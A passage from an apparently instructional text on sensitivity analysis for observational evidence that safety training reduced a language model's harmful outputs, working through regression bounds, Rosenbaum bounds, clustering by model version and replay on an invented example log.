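As before, γ is the hidden factor's effect on the outcome. The ratio in brackets comes from the data, and for topic in the example log it is −0.111/0.249, or −0.446. Suppose that half the variance of the topic label is noise. The noise variance is then 0.045, and γ is 0.0392, about twice topic's measured coefficient, because noise in the label shrinks that coefficient. The bias is 0.0392 × 0.045 × −0.446, or −0.00079, which is 43% of the estimate, the same as for a hidden factor as strong as topic. If only a fifth of the variance were noise, the bias would be 11% of the estimate. Noise would have to make up about 70% of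 the variance for the bias to account for the whole estimate. A developer can check part of this by having people relabel a sample of messages, although even a perfect topic label would be an imperfect guide to intent.

The formula also shows that, for a proxy of given quality, a stronger link with treatment (a steeper slope) means more leftover bias. The paper illustrates this with two simulated studies that have similar estimates (3.5 and 3.3) and robustness values (83% and 84%). The covariate predicts treatment much better in the first study, so that study is more exposed to what the proxy misses. The covariate's link with the outcome also nearly disappears in the first study, with a t-value of about −2 against 34 in the second, so someone looking for a benchmark could easily dismiss the covariate as unimportant in the study where it is the bigger problem.

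The paper's real example is smoking, which in the United States has become more closely tied to poverty. Among men, the reported ratio for a poverty index was between −0.0008 and 0.00002 in 1971–74 and between −0.350 and −0.215 in 2015–16. Much of this change seems to come from a difference in units. The standard error of the poverty coefficient is 200 times larger in the later survey, while those for age and education are only about twice as large, so the older survey probably recorded the index in hundredths. Correcting for this gives an earlier interval of about −0.08 to 0.002, which still does not overlap with the later one. The link became stronger, but the men's coefficient grew about sixfold rather than several hundredfold.

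Cinelli and Hazlett's bound allows the hidden factor to be correlated with the recorded covariates, but then it describes only the part of the factor that those covariates can't predict. Basu objects that that part is very hard to judge. To use the 2.3, an analyst has to form an opinion about the part of a user's intent that the topic label can't predict.

Diegert and colleagues' alternative, which they implement in *regsensitivity*, doesn't require this subtraction. They fit an imaginary regression of treatment on both the recorded and the hidden factors. Then they compare how much each group's contribution to the prediction varies, measured as a standard deviation. The smallest ratio that could overturn the result depends only on two quantities from the data:

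breakdown point = √(R²_YD / (R²_YD + r_D / (1 − r_D)))

R²_YD is the treatment's partial R² with the outcome, 0.031% in the example log. With topic's r_D of 0.444%, the breakdown point is 0.25, so hidden factors with a quarter of topic's influence on model version could explain away the result. Nearly all of the gap between this figure and the multiple of 2.3 arises because the breakdown point, like the extreme scenario, puts no limit on the hidden factors' link with harm. If we also remove that limit for Cinelli and Hazlett's confounder but keep it uncorrelated with topic, the corresponding figure is 0.26, so correlation with topic makes almost no difference here.

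Diegert and colleagues also provide a version that limits the link between hidden factors and the outcome, which is more realistic when harm is rare and partly due to chance. They let the analyst adjust for some covariates without using them as benchmarks. For example, a developer could adjust for country but compare hidden factors only with topic and past violations. Diegert and colleagues caution that a hidden factor is not logically guaranteed to be weaker than any of the recorded ones.

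## Apply Rosenbaum bounds to matched conversations

Regression and standardisation compare whole periods. An analyst can also use *matching*, which pairs each conversation the new model answered with a similar one from before the change. Analysts usually test a matched comparison against hidden confounding with Rosenbaum bounds, which the statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced in 1987.

The two conversations in a pair should share the same covariates. The example log has only topic, so the analyst can pair conversations at random within each topic. The 8,000 high-risk conversations from after the change pair with some of the 12,000 from before it, and the 88,000 other conversations from before pair with some of the 92,000 from after. That makes 96,000 pairs. Suppose they turn out like this (the split is invented, like the rest of the log):

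| Topic | Pairs | Harmful only before | Harmful only after | Harmful both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 8,000 | 200 | 89 | 8 |
| Other | 88,000 | 88 | 41 | 0 |
| All | 96,000 | 288 | 130 | 8 |

The test starts from Ronald Fisher's hypothesis that the training made no difference to any conversation, so each would have received the same label whichever model answered. If that is true, a pair with two harmless or two harmful conversations would look the same if they swapped dates, so it carries no information about the training. Only the 418 *discordant* pairs, in which one conversation is harmful and the other is not, can count for or against it.

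The results of large matched studies often depend on a few such pairs. In *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026) reanalyse the 1964 smoking study with a lung-cancer ratio of 9.17 and report that only 122 of its 36,975 pairs were discordant. The smoker died of lung cancer in 110 of those pairs and the non-smoker in 12.

### What Γ measures

If matching has removed all confounding and the training has no effect, the harmful member of a discordant pair is equally likely to come from either period. Hidden confounding could upset this balance. Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which it may make the odds of treatment differ between two matched conversations, so a randomised experiment has a Γ of 1.

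In a before-and-after log, the odds of treatment for any kind of conversation are the number after the change divided by the number before it. Before matching, these odds were 8,000 to 12,000 for conversations on high-risk topics and 92,000 to 88,000 for the others, a difference of a factor of 1.57. A hidden factor would therefore have a Γ of 1.57 if it were split as unevenly between the periods as topic was.

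The limit on each pair follows from a short calculation. Let a be the odds that the harmful conversation comes from before the change, and b the odds for its harmless partner. The pair can arise in two ways:

harmful one before, harmless one after: a/(1 + a) × 1/(1 + b)

harmful one after, harmless one before: 1/(1 + a) × b/(1 + b)

Matching ensures that one of these happened. Their chances are in the ratio a to b, so the chance that the harmful conversation is the earlier one is a/(a + b). Since a can be at most Γ times b:

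highest chance = Γ / (1 + Γ)

This limit is 1/2 when Γ is 1, 2/3 when it is 2 and 3/4 when it is 3. The worst case puts every discordant pair at the limit. The number of pairs in which the harmful conversation came first then behaves like the number of heads in 418 tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. The *worst-case p-value* is the chance of getting at least the observed 288. Heng and Small (2020) review this result in *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* and note that some arrangement of the hidden factor attains the bound in the standard model.

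### The test on the example log

For each Γ, the analyst calculates four quantities:

p = Γ / (1 + Γ)

expected count = 418 × p

standard deviation = √(418 × p × (1 − p))

z = (288 − expected count) / standard deviation

A normal table then converts z into a p-value.

| Γ | p | Expected count | Standard deviation | z | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 209.0 | 10.2 | 7.73 | below one in a trillion |
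| 1.5 | 60% | 250.8 | 10.0 | 3.71 | 0.0001 |
| 1.8 | 64.3% | 268.7 | 9.8 | 1.97 | 0.024 |
| 1.86 | 65.0% | 271.8 | 9.7 | 1.66 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 278.7 | 9.6 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 2.2 | 68.8% | 287.4 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

In a one-sided test, which counts only a fall in harmful outputs as evidence, the p-value passes 5% just above a Γ of 1.86 (about 1.85 with the exact coin-tossing formula). The stricter two-sided standard behind a 95% confidence interval gives a threshold of about 1.80. All three calculations treat the pairs as independent.

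A hidden factor spread as unevenly as topic could not explain the result, even if it predicted harm perfectly, because the worst-case p-value at a Γ of 1.57 is only 0.0005. The claim is weaker if the safety team requires a fall of at least 20%. A true risk ratio of 0.80 would already make the harmful conversation 1.25 times as likely to be the earlier one, so hidden confounding would have to explain only the remaining imbalance, and the threshold drops from 1.86 to 1.86/1.25, or 1.49.

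Published thresholds vary widely. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, puts the smoking study at about 6 and a study of coffee and heart attacks at 1.3. *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus*, which uses matched purchase records, reports values from 1.43 for buying a pastry with a breakfast drink to 7.22 for buying a condiment with lunch. The example log's threshold is towards the lower end, but the comparison is only a rough guide. What counts as a large hidden bias depends on which differences the matching has already removed, and here it has removed only differences in topic.

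### Splitting Γ into two associations

Γ limits only the hidden factor's association with model version. The worst case allows any association with harm, even a perfect one, as Cornfield's inequality does. *Amplification of Sensitivity Analysis in Matched Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum and Silber, 2009) translates each Γ into pairs of associations, where each pair has one association with model version and one with harm.

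Suppose that exactly one conversation in each discordant pair has some hidden trait. Let Λ (lambda) be the factor by which the trait multiplies the odds of being the earlier conversation, and Δ (delta) the factor by which it multiplies the odds of being the harmful one. The conversation with the trait is then the earlier one with probability Λ/(1 + Λ) and the harmful one with probability Δ/(1 + Δ). The harmful conversation is the earlier one if the trait's owner is both of these things or neither:

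chance = (ΛΔ + 1) / ((1 + Λ)(1 + Δ))

Turning this chance into odds gives the amplification formula:

Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) / (Λ + Δ)

A Γ of 1.5, for example, corresponds to a trait that doubles the odds of treatment and quadruples the odds of harm within a pair. If the two associations are equal, each is Γ + √(Γ² − 1). For the log:

1.86 + √(1.86² − 1) = 3.43

So a trait would have to multiply both odds by about 3.4 to bring the p-value to 5%. Multipliers of 2.5 and 5.7, or 10 and 2.2, would also do so. The E-value for the interval limit was lower, at 2.93, mostly because the two measures are defined differently. Amplification uses odds and assumes that exactly one member of every discordant pair has the trait.

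Amplification also covers other changes that coincide with the release. A filter introduced on release day has an infinite Λ, which reduces the formula to Γ = Δ. If that filter cut the odds of harm by a factor of 1.86, it would be enough to explain the significant result even if the training had no effect.

### Why more conversations help only up to a point

If the developer samples more conversations and the discordant pairs keep splitting in the same proportions, the threshold rises, but more and more slowly.

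| Pairs | Discordant pairs | Γ at which the p-value reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | 42 | 1.3 |
| 96,000 | 418 | 1.86 |
| 960,000 | 4,180 | 2.10 |
| 9,600,000 | 41,800 | 2.18 |
| no limit | no limit | 2.22 |

The ceiling is 288/130, or 2.22, the value of Γ at which the worst case predicts the observed split. Rosenbaum named it the *design sensitivity*. With enough data, the analysis will almost certainly detect a real effect if it allows for a Γ below the ceiling, and almost certainly miss it if it allows for a Γ above. Extra pairs reduce only the sampling error. *Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies with Continuous Exposures and Binary Outcomes* (2024) proves that the ceiling doesn't depend on the sample size or the significance level.

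Rosenbaum calculated how changes in study design raise the ceiling for a hypothetical treatment that shifts a continuous outcome by half a standard deviation. With five controls for each treated person, the ceiling is 2.58. Increasing every dose by half raises it to 4.06, while varying the doses around their original average raises it only to 2.97. Measuring three outcomes that the treatment affects equally raises it to 5.05 if the outcomes are otherwise unrelated, but only to 3.16 if their correlation is 0.5.

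A safety team could get a larger dose by comparing two models that are further apart in training. The study can then withstand more bias, but it may well have more bias too, because users have more time to change over the longer period. The team could also measure several outcomes, each a different kind of harm that the training should reduce. If one grader judges them all from the same reply, its errors will probably be correlated, and some of the gain from using several outcomes will disappear.

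Rosenbaum also found that using five controls instead of two raised the ceiling from 2.15 to 2.58. This gain doesn't carry over to rare yes-or-no harms, where almost every informative set contains just one harmful conversation. The ceiling then stays close to the ratio of the old harm rate to the new one, however many controls there are.

A developer with rare harms therefore needs a larger ratio, and can look for one by counting only the harms that the training targeted. Suppose 100 of the 300 expected harmful outputs and 100 of the 140 recorded ones were of a kind that the training didn't address. The targeted harms would then have fallen from 200 to 40, which would raise the ceiling from about 2.1 to 5. The developer has to name the targeted harms before seeing the results, or it could choose whichever categories happened to fall.

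The choice of test also matters if the grader gives a severity score. In an example from *Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study* (2014), the ceiling is 3.2 with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and 3.6 with a less common test on the same data. This difference can change the conclusion. *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) analyses 10,000 simulated pairs at a Γ of 5 and gets a worst-case p-value of 0.9985 from Wilcoxon's test and 0.0071 from Noether's. With yes-or-no labels, the choice matters little because the count of discordant pairs already contains all the information.

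### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

In the log, the worst case requires that in all 418 discordant pairs, the harmful conversation has the hidden trait and its partner doesn't. Lin, Fogarty and Xu use the smoking study to show how implausible this is. If the hidden factor is the gene variant on chromosome 15, everyone who died in a discordant pair must have carried it, and no surviving partner can have. Yet geneticists have found that one copy of the variant raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%. A hidden trait is also unlikely to match a language model's harmful replies perfectly, since some of them occur by chance.

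The assumption is less extreme than it looks because the bias can vary between pairs. Raiden Hasegawa and Dylan Small showed in 2017 that, for paired yes-or-no outcomes, an analyst can interpret the threshold as an average. In the log, the threshold corresponds to an average chance of about 65% that the harmful conversation is the earlier one.

Wu and Li (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies*, allow unlimited bias in some matched sets and calculate how much the rest would need to explain the result. In their study of smoking and cadmium in the blood, hidden confounding can explain the result only if at least one of the 512 matched sets has a bias above 82, at least 10% have one above 72 and at least 70% have one above 11. These conditions hold jointly at the 95% confidence level, with no correction for making several statements.

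Their method gives unlimited bias first to the pairs with the largest difference in outcome, which in the log are the discordant ones. Percentages of all 96,000 pairs would therefore be meaningless, because even 1% of them would include every discordant pair. Among the 418, explaining away the result at the 5% level requires all of the following:

- at least one pair with a bias above 1.86
- more than 10% of pairs with a bias above about 1.6
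- more than 20% with a bias above about 1.3
- roughly 30%, or 130 pairs, with at least some bias

The last condition is useful for judging rare but powerful factors, such as the abandoned jailbreak from the regression example. The jailbreak's Γ is infinite because no later conversation contains it, so we can't use the conventional threshold of 1.86 to rule it out. But we can count the pairs it affects. It appeared in 0.4% of earlier conversations and worked 45% of the time, so it would account for about 173 harmful conversations among the 96,000 pairs, more than the required 130. If it had produced only 50, the result would still be significant, provided nothing else was biased. The developer can check for such a jailbreak, because 288 conversations are few enough for people to read and search for a common trick.

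Lin, Fogarty and Xu instead limit how closely the hidden factor can track the outcome. In one version, each conversation's probability of having the trait must lie between g and 1 − g. With g at 0.1, the harmful conversation in a pair has at most a 90% chance of having the trait, and its partner has at least a 10% chance. For the smoking study, this raises the threshold from 5.59 to 14.45. A more conservative version, which doesn't restrict the hidden factor to two values, raises it to 8.84.

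The same formulas give a much smaller gain for the log, from 1.86 to 2.2 or 2.1. The figures for smoking are large partly because Γ grows very quickly as the underlying probability approaches 1. The lower limit on g is also hard to justify for model logs. It requires even the harmless conversations to have at least a 10% chance of having the trait, which excludes rare jailbreaks, among the most plausible ways for this claim to fail.

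Heng and Small consider hidden factors whose link with treatment varies with a recorded covariate. Γ has to cover the group where the link is strongest, so the standard analysis assumes too much bias in the other groups. Suppose a hidden factor shifts the odds by a factor of Γ in high-risk conversations but only by √Γ in the others. The log has 289 discordant pairs in the high-risk topic and 129 in the others. Applying the √Γ limit to the 129 raises the log's threshold from 1.86 to 2.10. But the analyst has to supply the relative strengths and can't confirm them from the log.

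When a log has many covariates, or continuous ones such as account age, the two conversations in a matched pair will differ slightly. Heng, Shen and Wang (2023) point out in *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* that Γ then has to cover these visible differences as well as the hidden ones. If the leftover imbalance is incompatible with a Γ of 1.2, the analyst should start from a higher value.

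The same imbalance can rule out some of the worst cases. Suppose harmful conversations tend to come from newer accounts. If those conversations were also much more likely to date from before the change, the earlier conversations in the discordant pairs should come from newer accounts, on average, than the later ones. If they don't, that pattern of bias doesn't fit the data. Heng and colleagues use the imbalance to build a confidence set for the treatment probabilities, then look for the largest p-value within that set. They find that this makes the test more powerful without requiring a model of how treatment was assigned.

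The gain for a safety log depends on which pairs the imbalance check covers. If it averages over all 96,000, a hypothetical bias in the discordant pairs could be offset by a tiny opposite bias in the other 95,582 pairs, which don't affect the test. The check would have to focus on the 418 discordant pairs, and this smaller sample gives a less precise measure of imbalance. The example log has no leftover imbalance to use because it matches exactly on its only covariate. Replayed pairs avoid the problem because both models answer the same conversation.

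### The counterpart for weighting

Sensitivity analyses of weighted conversations usually use the *marginal sensitivity model*. It limits the ratio between a conversation's true odds of treatment and the odds predicted from its recorded covariates, whereas Γ limits the ratio between the true odds of two matched conversations. The two limits are therefore not interchangeable. If the marginal model's limit is 1.5, the odds of two matched conversations could differ by a factor of up to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.

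Weighting the earlier conversations in the log to match the later mix of topics gives the 300 expected harmful outputs. With a limit of 1.5, the correct weight for the earlier harmful conversations could be as low as two-thirds of the weight used, which would lower the 300 to 200. The average weight of the harmless conversations can hardly change, because the total in each topic has to match the later traffic and nearly all conversations are harmless. The expected number can fall to the recorded 140 once the limit reaches 2.14. An analyst who ignores the constraint on the totals would let the harmless conversations gain weight too, and would wrongly conclude that a limit of 1.46 is enough to reach 140.

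*Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) extends this ceiling to weighted estimates, so a team that weights its data can also compare designs before choosing a sample size. Wu and Li note that the marginal model applies one limit to every unit, so it can also be criticized as too pessimistic. In 2022, Yao Zhang and Qingyuan Zhao proposed a version that limits the average strength of confounding instead.

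## Allow for the fact that a whole release is trained at once

Every interval and p-value so far treats the example log as 200,000 separate observations. That is reasonable for testing whether the new version gave fewer harmful answers than the old one on this traffic. A claim about training is different, because developers train a whole version at once, and every conversation that version answers receives the same treatment. For such a claim, a million conversations from two versions contain only two units, one with the training change and one without.

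### A sample of two

Two versions can differ even if nobody has changed the safety training. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) define the effect of a training change as the average result a training recipe would produce with the change minus the average result it would produce without it. They use averages because the same recipe can produce somewhat different models by chance. The example log contains only one version from each recipe.

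Suppose that retraining a model with the same recipe typically moves its harmful-output rate about 20% above or below the recipe's average (a standard deviation of 0.2 in the logarithm of the rate). The standard error of the log's risk ratio then has to include this variation twice, once for each version:

standard error = √(0.098² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.30

The 95% interval, which ran from 0.385 to 0.566, now runs from about 0.26 to 0.84. It would reach 1 if the standard deviation were 0.266. Even with unlimited conversations, a standard deviation of 0.275 would be enough. The log can't show how much versions from the same recipe vary, because it has only one version from each.

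Analysts often handle grouped data with *cluster-robust* standard errors, which allow observations in the same group to be correlated. According to *Pitfalls when estimating treatment effects using clustered data*, these standard errors can be much too small when only a few groups received the treatment, even if there are many groups overall. In the example log, only one group received the treatment.

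*Clustered Treatment Assignments and Sensitivity to Unmeasured Biases in Observational Studies* (Hansen, Rosenbaum and Small, 2014) works out Rosenbaum bounds for treatments assigned to whole groups. Its example is the 1998 floods in Bangladesh. The study pairs 27 flooded villages with 27 similar villages that stayed dry and compares how many days the children were ill. The data cover 291 children, but the test is based on only 27 pairs because the floods struck or spared whole villages. If chance alone had decided which village in each pair flooded, there would have been 2²⁷ equally likely arrangements.

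With a single pair of groups, treatment can be assigned in only two ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/2. Allowing for hidden bias raises that minimum to Γ/(1 + Γ), or 2/3 when Γ is 2. The matched analysis of the example log gave a p-value below one in a trillion at a Γ of 1, but only because it counted each discordant pair of conversations as separate evidence. Hansen and colleagues prove that an analyst can correct for this by dividing the test statistic by the square root of the number of individual pairs within each pair of groups. For the log, the z of 7.73 becomes 7.73/√96,000, or 0.025, and the p-value rises to about 1/2.

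A developer could get real evidence about safety training by comparing several pairs of versions that differ in little besides that training. The table shows how many pairs a one-sided test needs to reach significance at the 5% level if the safety-trained version comes out safer in every pair.

| Γ allowed between versions | Highest chance that hidden bias favours the trained version | Pairs needed |
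|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 6 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 8 |
| 3 | 75% | 11 |

### How strong a simultaneous change has to be

A release usually brings other changes with it. Consider a filter that starts on release day, so that it covers every conversation afterwards and none before. The confounder here is the lack of a filter, so its treatment ratio T is infinite, and the bounding factor simplifies:

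T × H / (T + H − 1) = H / (1 + (H − 1)/T), which approaches H as T grows

The largest possible distortion is therefore the filter's own effect on harm. In the example log, a filter that cuts harmful outputs by a factor of 2.14, which means removing 53% of them, explains the whole adjusted fall. The E-value of 3.71 is irrelevant because it describes a confounder whose two links are equally strong. Removing 43% of harmful outputs would bring the interval limit to no effect, and removing 42% would shrink the training's share of the fall to the safety team's minimum of 20%.

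If the analyst knows how much the filter removes, dividing it out of the observed ratio gives the part that remains for the training.

| Harmful outputs that the filter removes | Risk ratio left for the training | Upper limit from the log's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| 60% | 1.17 | 1.42 |

In the last row, the training made the model worse and the filter hid the change. Several small improvements can also combine to explain the log's result, since three independent safeguards that each remove 23% of harmful outputs reduce the total by a factor of about 2.2, which is enough.

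Published tests suggest that the effect of such changes varies widely. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) took 17 models that had obeyed most harmful instructions and added to their prompts a short reminder to act responsibly. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, a factor of only 1.07. But in the Anthropic tests described earlier, the claude.ai system prompt cut harmful responses by a factor of 2.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 11 for Claude Fable 5.1. Either of the Claude effects would be large enough to explain the example log.

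The difference between 2.5 and 11 also matters for the division in the table. The remainder is the training's effect with the filter on if the analyst measures the filter's effect on the old model, and with the filter off if the analyst measures it on the new model. These two effects can differ greatly, so a report should give both if possible.

A company can make other changes around the time it releases a model, as in the case of OpenAI's mental health figures. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 September, described plans to start routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models and to introduce parental controls within a month. OpenAI was testing the routing by 28 September, according to the statement that Willison reproduced, and deployed the new model on 3 October.

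If the model update had no effect, the other changes together would need to cut unsatisfactory responses by a factor of 2.86 for a 65% fall and 5 for the 80% fall. Some of the changes look too weak for this. A reminder to take a break doesn't change the model's answer, so it could affect the figure only indirectly, for instance by ending long conversations sooner. Routing is a more plausible explanation, but to produce a 65% fall by itself, it would have to reach 65% of the responses that would otherwise have failed, even if the other model never failed. If the other model failed half as often as the default one, routing every message would lower the rate by only 50%.

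OpenAI credits the reported 65% drop in self-harm failures in ordinary traffic to the new model and other safeguards together, but one of its tests gives some evidence of how much each contributed. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, OpenAI reports that the share of compliant answers rose from 77% for the previous GPT-5 model to 91% for the new one, so failures fell by 61%. If the new model had the same effect in ordinary traffic, the other safeguards would need to remove only about a tenth of the remaining failures to produce the 65% drop. But the model's effect in ordinary traffic could be larger or smaller.

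### Why Γ and the treatment-side partial R² offer no protection

Both parameters limit how unevenly a hidden factor is spread between the versions. Such a limit can be reasonable for user behaviour, because topics and languages rarely change completely overnight, but no finite limit is correct for a change introduced on release day. The filter's Γ is infinite, so the log's threshold of 1.86 does not rule the filter out. The regression bound also fails, because its term R²_D / (1 − R²_D) is 1 when the filter explains 50% of the variation in model version, 99 when it explains 99%, and infinite when it explains 100%.

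A short gap between the changes does little to help separate their effects. Suppose the later half of the log covers 30 days and the filter starts on the second day. If the training caused the whole drop in harmful outputs, the first day's 3,333 conversations should contain about 5 of them. If the filter caused it, they should contain about 10. Chance could easily hide that difference. In the regression, the filter would still explain about 94% of the variation in model version, so it could reduce the estimate to zero by explaining only 0.002% of the variation in harmful outputs.

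### The correction when there are many versions

If an analyst has dozens of versions, some with the training change and some without, treating the version as the unit can make a result look more robust to hidden confounding.

Strezhnev explains why for the regression method. Suppose treatment varies only between groups. A regression on individuals gives the same coefficient as a regression on group averages weighted by group size, but the two give different robustness values. A confounder that biases the estimate has to vary between groups, so it can explain only the part of the outcome's variation that lies between groups. The usual calculation allows it to explain the variation within groups as well. Strezhnev corrects for this with η², the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that group membership explains:

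R²_Y among individuals = η² × R²_Y among groups

corrected f = f / η

R²_Y and f have the same meanings as in the earlier regression analysis. Because η is at most 1, the correction can only raise the robustness value. The extreme scenario also needs correcting, because a group-level confounder can explain at most η², not 100%, in the regression on individuals.

Strezhnev reanalyses a study of whether Americans in counties more exposed to rising seas are more supportive of climate policy. The study has 2,845 respondents in 932 counties, and its original robustness value was 7.4%. Only 32% of the remaining variation in policy support lay between counties, so the correction multiplies f by 1.77 and raises the robustness value to 12.7%. In the extreme scenario, the confounder needs to explain 1.83% of the variation in exposure instead of 0.59%. The correction matters because party identification,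 the chosen benchmark, explains 0.51%, which is close to the uncorrected threshold.

For rare harms, the correction can be very large. Suppose the example log's 200,000 conversations had come from 40 versions, half of them with the training change, and the regression gave the same estimate. Suppose also that, after accounting for training and topic, the versions' harmful-output rates still varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Version would then explain only about 0.04% of the remaining variation, because nearly all of it is between conversations within the same version. Correcting for this raises the robustness value from 1.75% to about 58%.

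Strezhnev also recommends including group averages of individual covariates. The relevant covariate is the county's average because a respondent's party can confound the county comparison only if counties differ in their mix of parties. Including the averages lowered the climate estimate from 0.095 to 0.084 and gave a corrected robustness value of 10.9%. In a log with many versions, the corresponding covariate is each version's share of high-risk conversations.

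Benchmarking can mislead if it omits the covariates' group averages. A covariate that varies mostly within groups always looks less strongly linked to treatment than its group average does, so a test that assumes a hidden factor "as strong as" that covariate is too weak on the treatment side. On the outcome side, the error can go in either direction. Strezhnev's simplest recommendation is to run the regression at the level where treatment varies. Nobody has yet extended the method to intervals that allow for correlation within groups, so the correction applies only to the estimate.

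Hansen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using Rosenbaum bounds. When individual patients are selected for treatment, hidden bias can favour the sickest ones, but when whole clinics are selected, it can only favour clinics with many sick patients. In one of their calculations, where each group contains five people and a quarter of the variation lies between groups, the analysis can withstand a Γ of up to 7.47 with unlimited pairs of groups. The same formula gives about 3.5 if each group contains only one person. However, they show that ignoring the groups still exaggerates the evidence when there are few pairs or Γ is close to 1.

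Huang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies*, develop methods for weighted comparisons and study whether American hospitals with a certificate for excellent nursing have better results in emergency surgery. The data cover almost 2.5 million patients but only 38 certified hospitals and 368 others. Huang and colleagues find that leaving out a hospital-level factor tends to bias the result more than leaving out a patient-level one. This does not contradict Hansen and colleagues, who compare biases of equal Γ acting on groups and on individuals.

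Huang and colleagues also distinguish studies in which treatment changes who is in each group from studies in which it does not. For example, sicker patients may choose a hospital because of its certificate. The same problem arises when a company offers several models at once. People who dislike refusals may move their requests to the less cautious model, so the analyst has to adjust for who uses each model as well as for differences between the models.

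None of this works for a comparison of only two versions. Once the regression includes an indicator for the new model, no variation between versions remains, so η² is zero and the correction divides by zero. The group averages fail as well. High-risk topics make up 12% of one version's conversations and 8% of the other's, so the share identifies the version, and the regression can't separate the two. η² is zero here because there are no other versions to compare, so it doesn't show that the comparison is free of confounding.

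### Comparisons across public models

Since few outsiders can train large models, many researchers compare models that already exist. König and colleagues treat such work as an observational study in which each training run is one observation. They worry mainly about confounding by calendar time. Newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, but architectures and training data both changed over the same years, and developers increasingly include material that resembles the benchmark tasks. A comparison by release date cannot separate the effects of the two. Safety tests can be confounded in the same way, because later developers can train on public collections of harmful prompts.

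Adjustment would require data that companies often don't publish. König and colleagues note that companies commonly don't disclose the mix of training data, even for models with downloadable weights, and routinely keep the sizes of proprietary models secret. The samples are also small, and results can depend on what companies choose to publish, since some laboratories test many variants privately and report only the best score. The data can't test the assumption that the models are otherwise comparable. Combining many families of models gives a larger sample but averages over effects that may differ between families.

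Nakao and Takemoto gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. This ratio of 3.07 can't be attributed to safety training alone, because the two groups also differ in developer, release date and probably size, which the companies do not disclose. Nakao and Takemoto also reached the proprietary models through the providers' own interfaces but ran the open-weight ones locally. A safeguard that the providers apply at the interface would therefore cover every proprietary model and no open-weight one, and it would need to cut violations only by a factor of 3.07 to explain the gap between the medians.

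Their regression on 45 open-weight models estimates separate effects for size and release date. Larger models and newer models both had lower violation rates (t = −4.16 and −5.60, with 42 degrees of freedom), which gives robustness values of about 47% for size and 57% for release date. These are much higher than the log's 1.75%, partly because each observation is a model's average over 270 instructions, which removes most of the noise from single responses.

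A threshold of 57% is still not very reassuring for release date. Training data, general ability and developers' priorities all changed over the same period, and together they could plausibly explain more than half of the variation in date. The link with date could therefore reflect these changes rather than the advances in alignment methods that Nakao and Takemoto suggest. The calculation also treats the 45 models as independent, although they come from only four families and some are medical versions of other models in the study.

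Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from 13 families and reached a different conclusion about size from Nakao and Takemoto. They found no general link between size and resistance to attack, and in most families the larger models were more vulnerable. The two studies may have measured different things, because Nakao and Takemoto used plain instructions to a robot, while Li and colleagues scored each model by the most successful of several attacks. Newer models weren't always more resistant either. Three models from 2025 did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which came out in July 2024.

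Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps between families may indicate how much each company invested in safety, a cause their data do not record. They are more careful about architecture. The safest models activate only part of their network for each word, but Li and colleagues decline to credit this design because the companies' safety data, training methods and effort "are not directly comparable".

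Comparisons between models with a common ancestor are easier to interpret because they hold the original architecture and pretraining data fixed. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the success rate of one kind of attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after a company trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct further on another model's reasoning. Anything else that changed during that training would need to multiply the success rate by 7.4 to explain the whole increase. That would be a large effect, but this is only one pair of models, and the same kind of training made some other models more resistant to the attack.

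Nakao and Takemoto have a larger set of such pairs, matching 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical version had the lower violation rate in seven of the 14 pairs, so there is no sign of a consistent effect. The design is still promising, because if all 14 pairs had differed in the same direction, the result would have withstood a Γ of about 4.2 between the models in a pair.

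A developer could create pairs like these by training small models with and without the safety change and keeping everything else the same. König and colleagues regard small-scale experiments as strong evidence of cause and effect, and training enough of them solves the sample-size problem. The main risk is that the result won't carry over to the full-size model. Some behaviours appear only above a certain size, and conclusions about which training data to use can reverse when other training settings change. The two cross-model studies also differ on whether size improves safety, which is a reason to check at least one larger pair before relying on the small ones.

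## Estimate how strong the confounding is by replay and randomisation

The example log doesn't show how many harmful outputs the old model would have produced in the 100,000 conversations after the release. Adjusting for topic gives an estimate of 300, and the methods so far calculate how wrong that estimate would have to be to overturn the claim that safety training lowered harmful outputs. A developer that still has the old model can run it on those conversations and count the harmful outputs. This method, called *replay*, uses another model to regenerate the response to a stored conversation, so that the input stays the same.

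Suppose that every harmful output in the log came in the model's first reply. The developer gives the later users' opening messages to the old model, applies the same grader and finds 240 harmful replies (an invented figure, like the rest of the log). The difference between 300 and 240 comes from a hidden change in traffic, which made the later messages within each topic less likely to draw a harmful answer by a factor of 1.25. Explaining the whole adjusted fall would take a factor of 2.14. The new model produced 140 harmful outputs on the same messages, so the risk ratio is 140/240, or 0.58.

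Replay can also separate the effects of changes made on the same day, which no adjustment of the log can do. If a filter was introduced with the release, the developer runs both models with and without the filter. The figures are again invented.

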